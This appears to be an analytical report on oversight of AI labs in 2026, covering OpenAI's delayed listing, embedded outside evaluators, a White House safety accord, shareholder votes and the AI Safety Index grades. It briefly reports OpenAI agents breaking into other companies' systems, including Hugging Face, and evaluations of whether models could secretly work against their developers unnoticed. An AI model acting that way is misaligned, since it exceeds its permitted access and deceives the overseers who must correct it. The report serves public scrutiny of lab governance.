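In June, OpenAI filed confidential papers for a possible share listing. In September, Altman told Fortune's editor-in-chief that concerns about safety made it "an ill-advised moment to go public". Estrada (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* that he ruled out listing in 2026 and said the company had a lot to do on safety and did not feel pressure to list.

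The explanation is plausible. Pressure to meet quarterly forecasts appears to raise injury rates at other companies, and a newly listed lab that paused training for two weeks would have to explain the pause to shareholders. Altman also had a commercial reason to wait, because a company whose agents have just broken into someone else's systems will find it harder to sell shares at a good price.

The delay in listing OpenAI's shares has a drawback for oversight, because the company would have to publish a prospectus to list them. The prospectus would describe its board and the main risks to its business, and OpenAI would be legally liable for false statements in it. Most of what the public knows about Musk's power at SpaceX and the founders' special share at Anthropic comes from documents of this kind.

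### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic pledged in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On September 12, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could give directors a source of information that doesn't depend on the chief executive.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests of whether models behave as intended, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

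A team of six from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

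These terms give the evaluators some protection, since readers will at least know that something is missing, but they fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee who wanted to report a manager would probably not contact Apollo.

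OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Evaluators may ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations and OpenAI's decision to act without being legally required to, but says the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge.

A report that appears after four months can improve the company's methods, but the evaluators' findings can inform a release decision three weeks away only if they also warn the Safety and Security Committee before the report is finished.

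### The White House accord

OpenAI also presents the evaluations as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on September 29. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

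Among the signatories, the accord would change more at Meta and xAI, which had no board-level safety committees, than at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had them. A new committee could make directors at Meta and xAI better informed, but it would not stop Zuckerberg or Musk from replacing its members.

The outside auditor's task may be narrow. According to ITPro, OpenAI committed to independent assessments of its "safety controls". Even if an assessor found that every control works as the company claims, managers would still have to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

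In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He called the July break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations. If the case goes far enough for the two sides to exchange documents, the state could ask for the committee's minutes and find out what its members knew before OpenAI released Astra.

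## What investors, experts and raters say

Most of what outsiders know about a lab's oversight comes from documents the lab chose or was required to publish. Shareholders express opinions on that oversight in annual votes, and experts do so in surveys and ratings. These opinions can point out a weakness, but they don't show whether any arrangement has prevented a dangerous release.

### Votes at Alphabet and Meta

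In May and June 2026, shareholders of Meta and Alphabet voted on proposals to give every share one vote. Both failed, with 26.5% support at Meta and 31.1% at Alphabet. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), an article by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, reports that a majority of independent shareholders supported them.

Proposals about AI did much worse, averaging 7.6% of the vote at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in 2026, down from 9.8% in 2025 and 21.4% in 2024. The decline may reflect changes in the proposals rather than less concern about AI among investors. There were more proposals in 2026, and some had narrow aims. One, for an advisory council on AI for Amazon's workers, received almost no votes.

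Neither Alphabet nor Meta publishes voting results by share class, so analysts have to estimate how non-insiders voted. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) assumes that holders of the ten-vote shares followed the board's advice and leaves out all of those shares. *Meta AGM Results* subtracts Zuckerberg's votes from the totals in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

| Proposal | Official support | Estimated support without insiders' votes |
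|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Alphabet: report on oversight of AI training data | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: report on risks from AI misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Meta: one vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Meta: report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta: data protection review of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
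| Meta: study of linking executives' pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

The investor group Open MIC backed the misinformation proposal, and Open MIC's *Google’s AI Misinformation Risk* puts its independent support at 28.9%. Alphabet's shareholders cast 1,146 million votes for the proposal and 11,180 million against. The ten-vote shares carried 8,358 million votes. If all of those went against the proposal, the other shareholders cast only 2,822 million votes against it, and their support was

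1,146 ÷ (1,146 + 2,822) ≈ 28.9%.

Counting abstentions lowers this to the 28.6% in the table.

The ten-vote shares have 59% of all possible votes, but they carried about 68% of the votes cast on the proposal because many other shareholders did not vote. Even if all the other voters had supported the proposal, it would have received only about 32%.

The misinformation proposal would have failed even without the insiders' votes, because about 71% of the other votes also went against it. Insiders did decide the vote on equal voting rights, where support came close to the 32% maximum. The 95.9% estimate of support among the one-vote shares may be too high, because people outside Alphabet's leadership own about 8% of the ten-vote shares and may have supported the change. Even if all of them did, the figure would still have been about 80%.

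Open MIC says that support above 20% for a shareholder proposal generally shows substantial concern, and that many boards treat it as a reason to talk to investors. But these proposals are only requests. The one on voting rights, quoted in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, asks Alphabet's board to take "all practicable steps" towards giving each share an equal vote. The board could have refused even if a majority had voted for the proposal.

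### What investors might do with more votes

Investors who want more votes do not necessarily want to use them for safety. Nearly all votes by Alphabet's outside shareholders supported equal voting rights, but only 11.5% supported making the audit committee responsible for AI. Glass Lewis thinks investors hesitate to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution. Some investors may also have thought audit committees already have too much to do.

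In May, Meta's shareholders rejected a proposal to study linking executives' pay to child safety. Three months later, the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion over the issue. Only 11.1% of the votes other than Zuckerberg's supported the study, so the proposal would have failed even without his votes. Investors may have cared about children's safety but disliked this way of promoting it. Still, the vote weakens the argument that social media companies did harm because their founders were protected from investors.

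None of the AI proposals in the table asked the company to hold back a dangerous model. The most popular ones were about the data companies use to train AI, and an investor could have supported them simply out of fear of lawsuits.

A controller's votes can also protect a director whom other shareholders reject, which gives that director little reason to worry about what they think. John Elkann won re-election to Meta's board with 82.7% of the vote, but *Meta AGM Results* estimates that he had 44.6% without Zuckerberg's votes. Elkann had attended less than 75% of his board and committee meetings the year before, which may explain the opposition.

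### A 2023 survey of experts

For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent 50 recommendations for AI labs to 92 experts at labs, universities and civil society groups, and 51 replied. On average, the respondents agreed with every recommendation, including that labs should have a board risk committee and an internal audit team. Agreeing is easier when the question doesn't mention cost, so the survey is better evidence that experts found these practices reasonable than that they would prioritize any one of them.

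By 2026 several developers had a board committee for safety or risk. Anthropic's board has one for safety and risk, the OpenAI Foundation has its Safety and Security Committee, and Meta and Alphabet set up committees for wider business risks in 2025. These committees may provide little oversight in practice. Alphabet created its Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, and it met once that year.

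Developers have done less about audits. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, rates AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which reports that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Its reviewers found no internal or external audit of how Google DeepMind applies its safety rules. Anthropic has promised outside checks on whether it follows its procedures.

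### How the AI Safety Index rates company structure

For the July 2026 edition of the index, seven outside experts graded nine developers in six areas, using evidence gathered up to June 3. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The reviewers assess company structure under governance and accountability. They consider whether a company's legal form, ownership and directors' duties let it put safety ahead of short-term profit. They look for binding arrangements such as public benefit status, a body with power over the company, or a cap on investors' returns. The institute counts a cap in a company's favour, although Weiss's examples show that a cap can make owners less willing to pay for safety.

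| Developer | Governance and accountability grade | What the institute told reviewers about structure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | Public benefit corporation; a trust without a financial stake will eventually choose most directors |
| OpenAI | C | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit, whose committee oversees safety across OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | C- | For-profit company, part of Google |
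| Meta | D+ | For-profit company |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | For-profit company |
| xAI | F | Bought by SpaceX in February 2026; gave up its benefit corporation status in 2024 |
| Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral | F | For-profit companies |

Company structure is one of the four indicators behind each grade in the table. The other three concern whistleblowing, meaning how a company treats employees who report wrongdoing. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. If a reviewer weighted all four equally, structure would account for a quarter of one of the six areas, or about 4% of the overall grade.

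The evidence on structure comes almost entirely from legal documents, company announcements and press reports. The Future of Life Institute's entry on Meta doesn't mention that Zuckerberg can replace the board, and its entry on Google doesn't mention that Page and Brin can. The institute gave reviewers the same one-line descriptions of both companies in its previous edition. It also reused its summer 2025 description of Anthropic, so reviewers read that the trust would one day choose most of the directors, although the trust had gained that right in February 2026. The reviewers may have known more than the institute told them, but the published entries don't explain who can overrule whom.

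The xAI entry does include some of the company's conduct. In May 2025, xAI was still telling a court that it was a benefit corporation, a year after giving up that status.

The reviewers had more evidence about conduct when they graded whistleblowing. They marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it, and noted complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind. They found no clear policy and no reported incidents at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, and disagreed about how to treat that.

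The institute's separately graded review of safety rules covers in more detail whether anyone could stop a release. According to the reviewers, OpenAI's leaders can override the staff group that assesses risks, and Meta's rules give the board no power over releases. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. These findings also come from documents, and Meta's board could still use its general legal power to stop a release.

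The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to take companies' reports as true because it can't verify them. Its grades may be too low for companies that have good private practices but publish little, and too high for those with impressive rules. Five of the nine developers answered the institute's questionnaire, which counts in their favour.

Using the overall grades as evidence that trusts and foundations make labs safer would be circular, because the index counts such bodies as a strength. The risk assessment grades are somewhat more useful because they cover model testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+, although Google's founders control its parent company. Meta and xAI, which are also controlled by their founders, received a D+ and a D- respectively. Founder-controlled labs therefore received both relatively good and very poor grades, but five companies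 are too few to show why.

The institute finished collecting evidence before SpaceX listed its shares, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and before Anthropic's founders gained their special share. Anthropic's B grade therefore does not reflect the company's present structure.

### Ending founders' extra votes

A sunset, which ends a founder's extra votes, mainly helps the board enforce a decision to correct a leader. Once the extra votes end, a founder with a small stake can no longer replace the directors alone, which may also make directors more willing to object. The Alphabet proposal recommended phasing out the extra votes within seven years, or on another timetable that the board could justify. Studies differ on how long extra votes benefit shareholders, and none measures how ending them affects safety.

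Once a company has listed, the founders can vote down any such change, as they did at Alphabet and Meta. Open MIC therefore wants investors to insist on better terms before a listing, when they have the most influence. But a founder has less reason to give up votes if many investors will have to buy the shares anyway. Pension funds in New York and California complained that SpaceX would become "an unavoidable holding" once it joined the stock indexes their portfolios follow, Morningstar reports. Several index providers changed their rules to admit very large new companies sooner, but S&P Dow Jones Indices kept its rules, which exclude SpaceX for at least a year.

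### Safety committees with independent members

A board safety committee can help directors learn of an error, because its members have time to read test results that the full board would see only in summary. A committee that can also veto a release meets the second condition, the legal power to act. Independent members may be more willing to use that power, though whoever controls the company can still remove them.

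A Canadian church pension plan proposed making Alphabet's audit committee responsible for AI. The board replied that it already had technical expertise and a new Risk and Compliance Committee. All three members of the new committee also sit on the audit committee, and Roger Ferguson chairs both, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. This arrangement does little to help any investors worried about overworked audit committees. The White House accord also calls for a board committee, but a lab could satisfy that by assigning the work to directors who are already busy.

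The Future of Life Institute focuses on who has the final say. It wants Google DeepMind to appoint an executive responsible for risk and clarify who can stop a release, and it wants OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the staff safety group. Both changes would strengthen the legal power to act, but giving a staff group the final say could leave the board with less control over the group if it made a wrong decision.

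### Auditors who report to the board

Independent auditors also help a board learn of errors by checking whether a lab ran the tests it promised and whether managers reported the results accurately. The institute recommends an independent audit for Google DeepMind and some form of audit for Meta. It notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay outside testers, which could make the testers less independent. Outside testing can also come too late. OpenAI told the institute that some of it had finished only after employees were already using a model widely inside the company.

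Financial auditing has a similar weakness. Alphabet paid its auditor, Ernst & Young, $68.7 million in 2025, of which $30.8 million was for services other than the main audit. An auditor that earns this much from other work has a reason not to anger the managers who buy that work. A lab's board could reduce the problem by choosing the safety auditor itself, barring it from selling the lab other services, and reading its full report before managers summarise it.

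### Protected channels for employees

Protected reporting channels let employees tell directors about errors that managers have missed or hidden, so they also address the first condition. The institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. It recommends that Meta strengthen its whistleblower protections and that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek publish a policy.

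The better whistleblowing policies cover violations of the company's safety rules and let employees report anonymously. But even the leading companies scored at or near zero on some measures of how they handle reports, including standards for investigating them. An employee might warn about a model without knowing whether anyone would investigate before its release.

A channel for employees' warnings helps the board only if it reaches directors, not just the managers whose decision is in question. A promise of anonymity may offer little protection in a small team. If only five people tested a model, managers could probably guess which of them had warned the board, so employees also need protection against dismissal.
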